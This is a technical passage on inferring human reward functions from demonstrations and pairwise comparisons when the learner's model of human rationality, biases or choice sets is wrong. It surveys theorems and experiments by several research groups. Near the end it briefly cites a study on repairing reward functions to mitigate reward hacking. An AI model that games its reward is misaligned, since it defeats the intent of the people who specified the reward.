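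The grid experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they use five pieces of feedback rather than an unlimited number, and they fix the reward vector's length at 1, so it cannot shrink to half its size. The choice between the two routes to the table shows how much the fixed size matters. Suppose the owner's reward for a step on the rug is −1 and their β is 0.69, so that they choose the way round 80% of the time. Four of their five answers favour the way round. One learner considers only two possible rewards for a step on the rug, −1 and 0, and gives them equal prior probability. Another learner can choose any reward and picks the one that best fits the answers.

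| Assumed β | Belief that a rug step costs 1, not 0 | Best-fitting cost of a rug step, if it can be any size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 6.93 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 2.31 |
| 0.69 (true) | 72% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.23 |

The learner that can choose any cost avoids the rug in every row, as the theorem predicts. Once the assumed β exceeds about 1.6, the answers push the learner with two candidates toward the false conclusion that the rug doesn't matter, and more answers in the same proportion make it more confident. At any assumed β between 0 and 1.6, more answers lead it to the truth. Ghosal and colleagues observed the same asymmetry, but here it does not depend on a shortage of data. Their experiments combine scarce data with rewards of a fixed size, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the damage.

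### When the learner already knows the size of a reward

Even a learner that considers every possible value can go wrong if it knows the size of one reward in advance. Suppose it knows that the early item is worth 1 and has to infer the value of the late item, which is 3. There is no discounting, and the person's β is 0.5, but the learner assumes it is 1. The person takes the late item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)), or 73%. At β = 1, a difference in value of 1 would produce the same probability, so the learner infers that the late item is worth 2.

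The learner still ranks the late item above the early one, but it errs when it has to choose between one late item and 2.5 early ones. It takes the early items and collects 2.5 instead of 3.

Showing the learner this choice does not fully correct the error. The person prefers the late item to 2.5 early ones 56% of the time. If the learner sees both types of choice equally often, its best estimate of the late item rises to 2.44, which is still too low. A learner that has to infer both values settles on 0.5 for the early item and 1.5 for the late one, half the true values, and correctly chooses the late item. Skalse and Abate's theorem requires that the learner can always find a reward function, among those it considers, that matches the observed behaviour. The theorem does not apply to the learner that knows the early item's value, because no value of the late item reproduces both percentages.

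Underestimating β is also unsafe here, because it makes the learner exaggerate the difference from the known reward, whereas overestimating β shrinks it. If the learner assumes 0.25, it infers that the late item is worth 5 and will give up four early items to get one late item.

Designers fix the scale of a reward when they enter a known cost, such as the price of electricity. Combining several kinds of feedback has a similar effect, because no single rescaling can correct a different error in each kind. For example, an owner's β might be 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, while the robot assumes 1 for both. If the robot learns about the rug only from demonstrations and about spills only from comparisons, it will give the rug a tenth of its true weight and spills ten times theirs. A wrong β is therefore harmless to a learner that relies only on plentiful demonstrations, but it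 can distort trade-offs once the learner also uses other evidence.

### Can a fitted β make up for a bias?

People are systematically biased as well as noisy, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the most intense moment of a run (extremal bias), or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. All of them chose with β = 1 according to their own distorted values, so the default learner assumed the right amount of noise. Neither learner modeled the bias, but the fitted learner could treat part of it as additional noise.

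With demonstrations, fitting β reduced the performance loss for short-sighted people and for those with extremal bias, though often not to the level of a learner that knew the exact bias. It made no difference for optimists. For a simulated person with both short-sightedness and extremal bias, the loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. The margins of error were around 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart. Fitting β also helped with the same two biases in a simulation of a car on a three-lane road.

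A β fitted using known reward functions has to carry over to the unknown one. For short-sighted people it does, because nearly the same β fits their behaviour under every reward function. For optimists the best β varies much more, and under strong optimism or pessimism no combination of β and reward function comes close to matching people's behaviour. A close fit can still fail to identify the reward function. With a discount factor of 0.1, a Boltzmann model can match short-sighted demonstrations almost perfectly, but nearly all the candidate reward functions match them equally well.

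The benefit also depended on the kind of feedback. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted comparisons by discounting later rewards within each run, fitting β substantially reduced the loss. This improvement held over a narrower range of discount factors than with demonstrations, because outside that range even a learner with the true model recovered the reward function poorly. With short-sighted stops, the improvement was slight and not statistically significant. These results concern how much a better β can reduce the loss, so they do not establish that comparisons suffer less from the bias before β is fitted.

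Lowering the default β provides some of the benefit of fitting. With short-sighted demonstrations, the default learner came closer to the fitted one when the researchers lowered β from 1 to 0.5, and fell further behind when they raised it to 5. A low β allows for many kinds of error, including some that are not really noise.

### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when β was high, but comparisons were the most informative when β was low, even though a demonstrator picks from a huge number of possible runs. They calculated the expected information gain, which is how far an answer is likely to move the learner's belief, measured by KL divergence. They used the same β for every kind of feedback and let the learner ask the most informative question of each kind.

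This is because most of the options open to a demonstrator may be uninformative. Suppose the owner can choose among ten routes, and the values of only two depend on how the owner feels about the rug. One of the two is worth 1 and the other −1, depending on the owner's taste, while the other eight are worth 0 to any owner. At β = 5, the owner takes one of the two revealing routes 95% of the time. At β = 0.5, they do so only 22% of the time, and otherwise the robot learns nothing about the rug. If the owner is instead asked to compare just the two revealing routes, they give the right answer 73% of the time even at β = 0.5.

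One weakness of comparisons is that the learner has to know what to ask about. If the owner cares about noise and not about the rug, a comparison of rug routes is wasted, whereas a reliable demonstrator would show the preference for quiet without being asked. In an artificial example with many such possible concerns, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations became better than comparisons once β rose above about 1. The exact threshold depends on how many possible concerns and uninformative options there are. Their finding therefore supports comparisons for unreliable people only if the learner can choose good pairs.

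A learner that selects its own questions uses β both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested these uses separately by correcting β for one and keeping the default for the other. In one test, the person's true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Correcting β helped most with choosing questions, because the default learner underrated comparisons. In another test, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the default was 10. Correcting β then helped most with interpreting answers, because the default learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, which were a good choice, but treated them as far more reliable than they were.

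### Seven people in the same grid

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth, rotating through all five, for a total of 35 trials.

Fitting β clearly improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was strongest when the learner could choose between the two kinds (p = 0.0001). These results agree with the simulations, but the researchers had made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and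 could see how many steps each run had spent on each colour. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations first, so they had more practice when they reached the comparisons.

The study therefore shows that β can differ greatly between two interfaces and that a learner does better when it accounts for the difference, but not that demonstrations are inherently noisier. It also had only seven participants, and five trials from the same person are not independent. Calibration in general has a further limit, because the participants pursued rewards that the researchers had given them, and people may be more or less consistent when they act on their own wishes. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to get someone to internalize a given reward function, and leave methods that avoid this step to future work.

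### The cost of a low estimate

They advise designers who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. This is reasonable when feedback is sparse or the learner considers only rewards of a fixed size, but it slows learning. In the example with the two routes and two possible costs, if four in five answers continue to favour the way round, a learner with the true β of 0.69 needs about 15 answers to become 95% sure that the rug matters. A learner that assumes 0.1 needs about 54. A low β also makes the learner overestimate how much other rewards differ from those whose size it knows, and can lead it to avoid the kind of feedback that the person gives most reliably.

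Lowering β equally for all feedback does not help when most of the feedback is wrong in the same direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained a small language model on comparisons between a correct answer and one that reflected a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. They labelled the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training and less than 2% of the time afterwards, with roughly the same result whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Lowering β makes each comparison count for less, but the biased comparisons still outnumber the others by three to one.

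Accuracy rose to 67.6% when Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison, using another language model's estimate of whether the preferred answer reflected a bias. The improvement depended on how well that model recognised each bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases where the model picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four where it did little better than chance.

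## How badly do demonstrations mislead when the demonstrator is misread?

A wrong β makes a learner give demonstrations too much or too little weight. Other errors can make it treat a bias as a preference, as with the short-sighted owner who walks across the rug. The proofs by Hong and colleagues and by Skalse and Abate show why the damage from such an error is gradual in some cases and abrupt in others.

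### A tiny error in exactly the wrong place

Hong and colleagues begin with a negative theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a wheel to any angle. For any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a conceivable demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model, measured by KL divergence, in every situation and under every reward function, but who still leads the learner to infer a reward function far from the true one. They put the squared error at more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions, which is too high if the learner's answer falls in the middle of the range of candidates. But the construction works for any true reward function, so the error can be as large as that range allows.

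In their example, a person makes a single decision by choosing a number between 0 and 1. The unknown parameter θ is also between 0 and 1. Low actions are best when θ is near 0, and high actions are best when θ is near 1. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is almost 0, but when θ is below 0.001, this person gives a tiny band of actions around 1 a billion times its usual weight. If the band is narrow enough, it still holds almost none of the total probability, so the person's behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts.

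The theorem requires only that each observed action have the highest probability density, which is possible even if the density is a spike so thin that the demonstrator would almost never take that action. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because the bias sits exactly on the actions in the dataset, and they consider it unlikely in practice. With many demonstrations drawn at random from the same person, the spike would barely affect the result.

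### When the damage stays in proportion

Their positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out quirks like the spike. Under that assumption, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the average divergence D. The published proof drops a term that could be negative, but with unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same bound.

Each candidate reward function is scored by the learner's average surprise, the average of −ln(the probability it gave to each observed action). The person's own randomness sets a floor on the scores, and the true reward function scores exactly D above it. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest score, which must lie between the floor and the true reward function's score, so the chosen and true reward functions' scores differ by at most D. If the score curves upwards everywhere with curvature of at least c, a candidate at distance d from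 the lowest point scores at least c · d²/2 higher. The squared distance between the chosen and true reward functions is therefore at most 2D/c.

The choice between an item worth 1 now and an item worth 3 two steps later can be used to check the theorem. If the learner considers values between 0 and 3 for the late item, c is about 0.105. For a person who discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, D is 0.022, so the theorem limits the error to 0.65. The actual error is 0.57. For a person who discounts by a factor of 0.5 per step, the limit is 3.3, which is wider than the whole range of candidate values, so the theorem rules out none of them. The actual error is 2.25.

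Strong log-concavity allows only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again as the parameter keeps rising. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not turn them towards vanilla. But the condition fails in some simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine cells in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds.

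Two corollaries tie D to particular biases. If a person plans with a discount factor γ while the learner assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. If the person has false beliefs about how the world responds to actions, the bound has the same form. The largest error in any action's outcome probabilities replaces |γ̃ − γ|, and the denominator becomes (1 − γ)².

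These bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, D could be as high as 500. In the two-item example, a divergence of 0.57 was enough to make the learner choose wrongly. The corollaries guarantee that the damage disappears as the error in the human model does, but they do not show that any realistic error is harmless. Hong and colleagues go too far when they infer that each refinement of the human model makes the learned reward function more accurate, because a better model lowers the upper bound on the reward error, but the error itself can still increase.

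### Grids, moon landings and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on 8-by-4 grids where 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. A demonstrator can head past pools of lava to a distant goal or go to a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. The learner infers only the goal's reward, from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. The true value is 3.

Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was close and safe. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The researchers calculated each demonstrator's behaviour exactly, so the results contain no sampling noise. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

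The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had completed only part of their training.

In a test with real human behaviour, ten of the researchers' colleagues played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled runs and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then gave the learner a series of human models, each a mixture of this policy and a nearly perfect pilot. The error in the inferred position fell smoothly as the human policy's share of the mixture grew.

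This is encouraging, but the tests favoured the learner, which had to infer only one number in each. The mixtures also moved the human model straight towards the truth, whereas a designer refining a model by hand may improve one part and make another worse. A policy fitted to ten people's pooled runs also averages over the differences between them.

### Why a guarantee is impossible when any reward function might be true

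Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that covers every reward function a person might have. They write f for the learner's human model and g for the person's actual behavior, both of which map a reward function to a policy. The learner observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and settles on some R for which f(R) is the same policy. The model f is ε-robust to g if every such R is within a distance ε of R*, whatever R* is.

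The definition also requires that the learner come within ε when its model is correct, that the model be able to produce every policy the person might show, and that f and g differ. Skalse and Abate measure the distance with STARC, where the maximum of 1 means that two rewards rank policies in opposite order.

For the Boltzmann model, they show that an error passes this test if and only if the person behaves just as the model would under some other reward function within ε of their own, so a tolerable bias must look like a slight difference in preferences.

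Few biases pass this test. One theorem shows that no continuous model, one in which small changes to the rewards make only small changes to behaviour, is robust to small disturbances of the person's policy. Suppose each of the two steps on the rug has a reward of either −0.001 or +0.001. At β = 1, the owner takes the way round 50.05% of the time if the reward is negative and 49.95% if it is positive. A slight preference for straight lines is enough to make an owner who dislikes the rug look like one who likes it, although the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1.

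Skalse and Abate concede that this example is not very worrying by itself, because few people have rewards so close to zero. But excluding small rewards doesn't help. A reward function can contain large numbers and still have almost no effect on behaviour if most of it cancels out along every route, like a bonus for entering the hallway and an equal penalty for leaving it. Still, the owners in these examples are almost indifferent, and confusing them lowers the reward by only 0.002 per trip. A STARC distance doesn't show how small this loss is, because it rescales all reward functions to the same size.

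Their theorem on discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, can walk straight to the table for a reward of 1, or go through the hallway, which takes one step to enter and another to leave. Ann gets no reward for either step. Ben loses 900 on entering and gains 1,000 on leaving. Both plan with a discount factor of 0.90, although 0.91 would reflect what they really want.

When Ben plans, he values the hallway at −900 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, the same as Ann does. At β = 1, each of them walks straight to the table 73% of the time. Judged at 0.91, however, the hallway is worth −900 + 910 = 10 to Ben, ten times as much as the direct route, and still 0 to Ann. Their demonstrations are identical, so a learner that assumes 0.91 must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

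With larger amounts, a smaller difference between the discount factors would produce the same conflict. Two such reward functions can also be almost 1 apart, which is the maximum distance. Any single answer is then about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, which is why the theorem's figure is 0.5.

False beliefs about the world have the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a person on a grid who thinks the floor is slippery, so that a move to the right is equally likely to end straight to the right, diagonally above or diagonally below. Under one reward function, all three outcomes are worth 1. Under another, moving straight to the right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2, which also averages 1. With moves to the left as the mirror image, the person behaves identically under both. But if the floor is dry, one reward function favours going right and the other favours going left.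 Misjudging the outcome of one action in one situation is enough to void the guarantee.

### What separates the two verdicts

Ben's case also shows when the optimistic view holds. Suppose the learner already knows that entering the hallway has a reward of −900 and the direct route has a reward of 1, but doesn't know the reward L for leaving. Using its assumed discount factor of 0.91, it solves −900 + 0.91 × L = 0 and gets 989 instead of 1,000. Only this value fits the data, it is off by 1.1%, and the error shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches 0.90. If all the rewards were a thousand times smaller, the error would be 0.011 instead of 11, which is why R_max appears in the bound by Hong and colleagues.

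The robot still makes the wrong choice. With L at 989, it values the hallway at 0, so it walks straight to the table and collects 1 instead of 10. The error in the parameter is small, but the robot ranks the two routes in the wrong order.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions under consideration | A parameterised family with a limit on the size of rewards | All of them, unless the designer excludes some |
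| How many fit the demonstrations | One | Any number |
| What the result describes | The average over datasets | The worst case over true reward functions |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Change in the ranking of policies |

Large amounts that almost cancel also occur in everyday decisions. Studying for an exam or going to the dentist is unpleasant now and beneficial later, and the two effects can be close enough in size that a small change in discounting reverses the decision. Ben's amounts are extreme, but a learner is likely to encounter milder versions of his case wherever people put off something unpleasant.

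Skalse and Abate explain how ruling out some reward functions in advance could restore a guarantee. Suppose a designer can name a set that contains the true reward function with 95% probability, and the learner picks from that set whenever something in it fits. If the human model is ε-robust within the set, the learned reward function is within ε of the truth with at least 95% probability. The set might contain only simple reward functions, for example, but it is hard to know that the true one is among them. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), brings their theorems into one framework and adds results for wider classes of policies. They still conclude that nobody will fully eliminate ambiguity and misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.

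A designer can also watch the same person in different surroundings. If Ben starts in the hallway and can stay or leave, he leaves at once, whereas Ann has no preference. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds a learner on this idea. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations in those expected to be most informative.

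The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the weights. If the demonstrator matches the human model, the loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. If the model is wrong, for instance about the noise level, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

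Here too the degradation is gradual, under assumptions much closer to those of Hong and colleagues than to those of Skalse and Abate. But the guarantee is weakest when the demonstrator is highly suboptimal, which is when the learner needs it most. Ben counts as highly suboptimal because he usually gives up 9 points by walking straight to the table, so the guarantee allows a large error.

### When the wrong bias costs more than the bias

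Theorems about small errors are little help with the large ones that designers make when they ignore a bias altogether. Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions per situation and 64 possible reward functions. A learner used exact Bayesian updating to infer the reward function from the demonstrations. It was scored by log loss, −ln(the probability it gave to the true reward function), so lower is better. A learner that ignores the demonstrations scores ln 64, or 4.16.

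If the learner knew the exact bias, the bias often helped it infer the reward function. For every bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found some strength at which 30 steps of biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than 30 steps of perfect behaviour. This is because an ideal planner may act the same way under many different reward functions, while a biased planner's actions vary more with the reward.

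The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where a learner that knows nothing scores 1.39 and lower is better. A learner with the correct model of the driver scored 0.69 when the driver planned three steps ahead but 1.38 when the driver planned seven. The short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them and otherwise merged between two cars. The far-sighted driver merged whatever their preferences, so their driving revealed almost nothing about those preferences.

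Chan and colleagues then had the learner treat everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This mattered much more than which bias the person had when the learner modelled the bias correctly. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial beliefs. In one of their examples, a person on an icy grid plans no more than four steps ahead and heads for the only reward within that distance. The learner assumes that the person could see the other reward too, so it concludes that the chosen reward can't be much smaller than the other.

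The size of this effect depends partly on the set-up. A β of 10 makes the learner very confident, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Experiments by Ghosal and colleagues with short-sighted demonstrators suggest that a lower β would have reduced the damage. Log loss also measures the learner's beliefs, and a learner can act well even if it gives the true reward function a low probability.

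A rough model of the bias recovered much of the loss. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed β = 10. So did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon. These results are consistent with Hong and colleagues' view that partly improving the human model is worthwhile. They also suggest that designers should worry about leaving out a bias before getting its size exactly right.

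### Mistaking an ordinary demonstrator for a teacher

A learner can also mistake the demonstrator's purpose. Milli and Dragan call a robot literal if it assumes the person is just doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes the person is teaching. They proved that a pedagogic robot watching someone who is just doing the task never does better than a literal robot watching a teacher, whatever the task.

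The proof takes three steps. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that the two share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then

U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(actor, literal) ≥ U(actor, pedagogic).

A literal robot assumes that the demonstrator is merely acting, while a pedagogic robot assumes that the demonstrator is teaching. Each robot responds in the best possible way to the kind of person it assumes, so the other robot cannot do better with that person. A teacher adapts their behaviour to help a literal robot. A literal robot that mistakes a teacher for someone merely acting therefore misses part of the lesson, but it still learns at least as much as it would if its assumption were correct. A pedagogic robot that makes the opposite mistake treats incidental actions as deliberate signals.

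Milli and Dragan checked this against an existing experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others were told that a learner would see their route, and they also received the points the learner then earned. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

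As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were acting without trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly. In simulations where teachers behaved exactly as the pedagogic robot expected, the pedagogic robot did better.

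Part of the explanation is that people who are asked to teach don't always do so. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan infer that the literal robot is less sensitive to these unknown departures. As with β, the safer assumption is the one that leads the robot to infer less from each action.

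They also tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour better. The robot's inferences did not improve, and they constructed a case in which better prediction makes inference worse. In this case, people with two different goals give nine demonstrations of three types. One model assigns the nine demonstrations four times the probability that a rival model does, but it assigns the correct goals a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% under the rival. The rival is wrong about how often people with one of the goals give an unmistakable demonstration, but this error does no harm because such a demonstration reveals the goal anyway.

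### Why behaviour cannot reveal its own biases

Because assuming the wrong bias does so much damage, a learner might try to infer the bias and the goal together, which requires more than observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

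Suppose an owner crosses the rug every morning. Perhaps they dislike stains but are in a hurry. Behaviour alone fits three stranger explanations equally well:

- The owner wants nothing at all and walks by habit.
- The owner wants to take exactly these steps and is perfectly rational.
- The owner hates taking exactly these steps and always does the opposite of what they want.

More observations would not help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows what the owner would do in every situation.

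Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what the owner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the owner's behaviour, and the three strange ones contain almost nothing else, so they are among the shortest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to a program, so a sensible account of someone's wishes and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

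Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. As support, they cite the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple recipe. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is short.

The theorem rules out inferring what people want from their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, but a learner that starts with further assumptions might still succeed. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wishes and rationality that they did not learn from observation.

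One such assumption is that people act sensibly in the world as they imagine it. Reddy and colleagues use this assumption to let the learner infer a person's false beliefs. If a Lunar Lander pilot always lands short of a pad whose position is known, the learner can infer how strong the pilot thinks the engines are. It can then correct for that belief when it does not know where the pad is. According to Hong and colleagues, learning these beliefs explicitly made the inferred reward function more accurate. They also mention that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases of any form from demonstrations of similar tasks, but this proved difficult without prior knowledge.

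*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) replaces the assumption with a learner that is trained on earlier demonstrations to relate behaviour to goals. For general kinds of behaviour, the training demonstrations must come from people who behave in the same way as those whose goals the learner will later infer. A designer therefore needs demonstrations whose goals are already known, much as Ghosal and colleagues needed known reward functions to fit β.

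Beliefs and habits also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring people's limitations, including work by Reddy and colleagues, assumes a person's policy stays fixed. A pilot who has crashed three times will fire the engines differently on the fourth attempt, and a learner that still corrects for the old mistake will infer the wrong location for the landing pad.

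## Do pairwise comparisons hold up better?

A learner that watches a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done. When it asks for a pairwise comparison, it supplies both options itself, so it can't misspecify the set of options. But it still has to assume what people look for when they compare two options, and the usual assumption fits people poorly.

### The cost of guessing the options

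Suppose the owner of the cup-carrying robot knows only two routes to the table. One has two steps on the rug and the other has four. The owner dislikes the rug and takes the first. The robot thinks a step on the rug is equally likely to have a reward of −1 or +1, assumes β = 1 and treats the routes as otherwise equal. Its conclusion depends on the choice set it assumes:

| Rug steps on the routes in the assumed choice set | Belief that the owner dislikes the rug |
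|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (correct) | 88% |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 12% |
| 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 44% |

If the robot assumes routes with 0, 1 and 2 rug steps, the owner appears to have passed up two cleaner routes, so the robot concludes the opposite of the truth. Adding the four-step route reduces the error, because the owner then also appears to have avoided a worse route.

Freedman and colleagues compared five kinds of choice-set error in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, where lava covered some of the squares. The learner knew the reward for reaching the goal and had to infer the rewards for touching lava and for each time step. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their real choice set. For each kind of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of real and assumed choice sets per grid, which makes 24 trials. They measured performance loss against a learner that knew the real choice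 set, so a negative loss means the error helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | Error in the assumed choice set | Mean performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The mean of 2.059 comes from a few large losses, and one trial with a loss of 24.7 accounts for half of it. The worst inferences occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. This can happen only if the learner adds better options than the person had and leaves out the worse ones the person rejected.

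Freedman and colleagues also proved that some errors cancel out on average. Suppose a person would give the same feedback, c, from either of two choice sets, X and Y. Let R(X, c) be the true return the robot earns if it assumes X. If the real set is X and the robot assumes Y, the loss is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). In the reverse case, the loss is R(Y, c) − R(X, c). The two losses sum to zero, so the expected loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely.

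That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a designer who always assumes too small a set makes only one of the two mistakes, and nothing offsets it. The condition also fails for people who make occasional mistakes, because they will sometimes pick a poor option that only one of the sets contains.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set. Their trials support this only weakly, because adding options gave an average benefit of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 trials. The better reason is that a large set is less likely to omit options the person rejected. But a large set can also mislead the learner. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so it gave a long one that touched lava. The learner assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the resulting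 loss was 0.67.

All of these experiments used demonstrations. In a comparison, the real and assumed choice sets are the same by design. If someone shows the shopper both bags of peanuts side by side and asks which is better, the shopper is unlikely to overlook the cheaper one.

### Two models of what people judge

When people compare short clips, the learner needs to know what makes one clip better than another in their eyes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) notes that most methods still assume people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. This is the partial-return model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the partial returns of the two clips. The regret model that Knox and colleagues propose uses regret instead. With β = 1, it gives

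P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1))).

Without chance events, regret is V(start) − (partial return + V(end)), as before. In general, it is the total shortfall of the actions in the clip:

regret = Σ (V(s) − Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then following the best policy. A sensible action adds no regret even if it turns out badly.

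Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal six steps away. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

The starting value is −6. After two steps towards the goal, the value is −4, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. After two steps away, the value is −8, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

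The models agree about complete trajectories that start in the same state and involve no chance events, because no value remains at the end and the starting value cancels out. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences between complete trajectories in its simulations. However, these preferences make it harder to infer which part of a long trajectory determined the choice.

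### How well the two models fit real answers

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people they recruited online. The participants first learned the dollar value of each outcome by steering a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a little. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

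The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The typical (geometric mean) probabilities they assigned to the answer people chose were 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model still leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more between start and finish, a tendency the partial-return model doesn't capture.

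The choice of model had less effect on the final policies. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set and trained a policy on that reward function. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

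In this task, the learner mainly needed more data when it used the less accurate partial-return model. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help that model, and without them its policy did worse than random behaviour. So how gracefully comparisons degrade can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what a learner could recover if people followed its model of them exactly and compared every possible pair of clips any number of times. They call a model identifiable if all the reward functions that best fit these answers have the same set of optimal policies.

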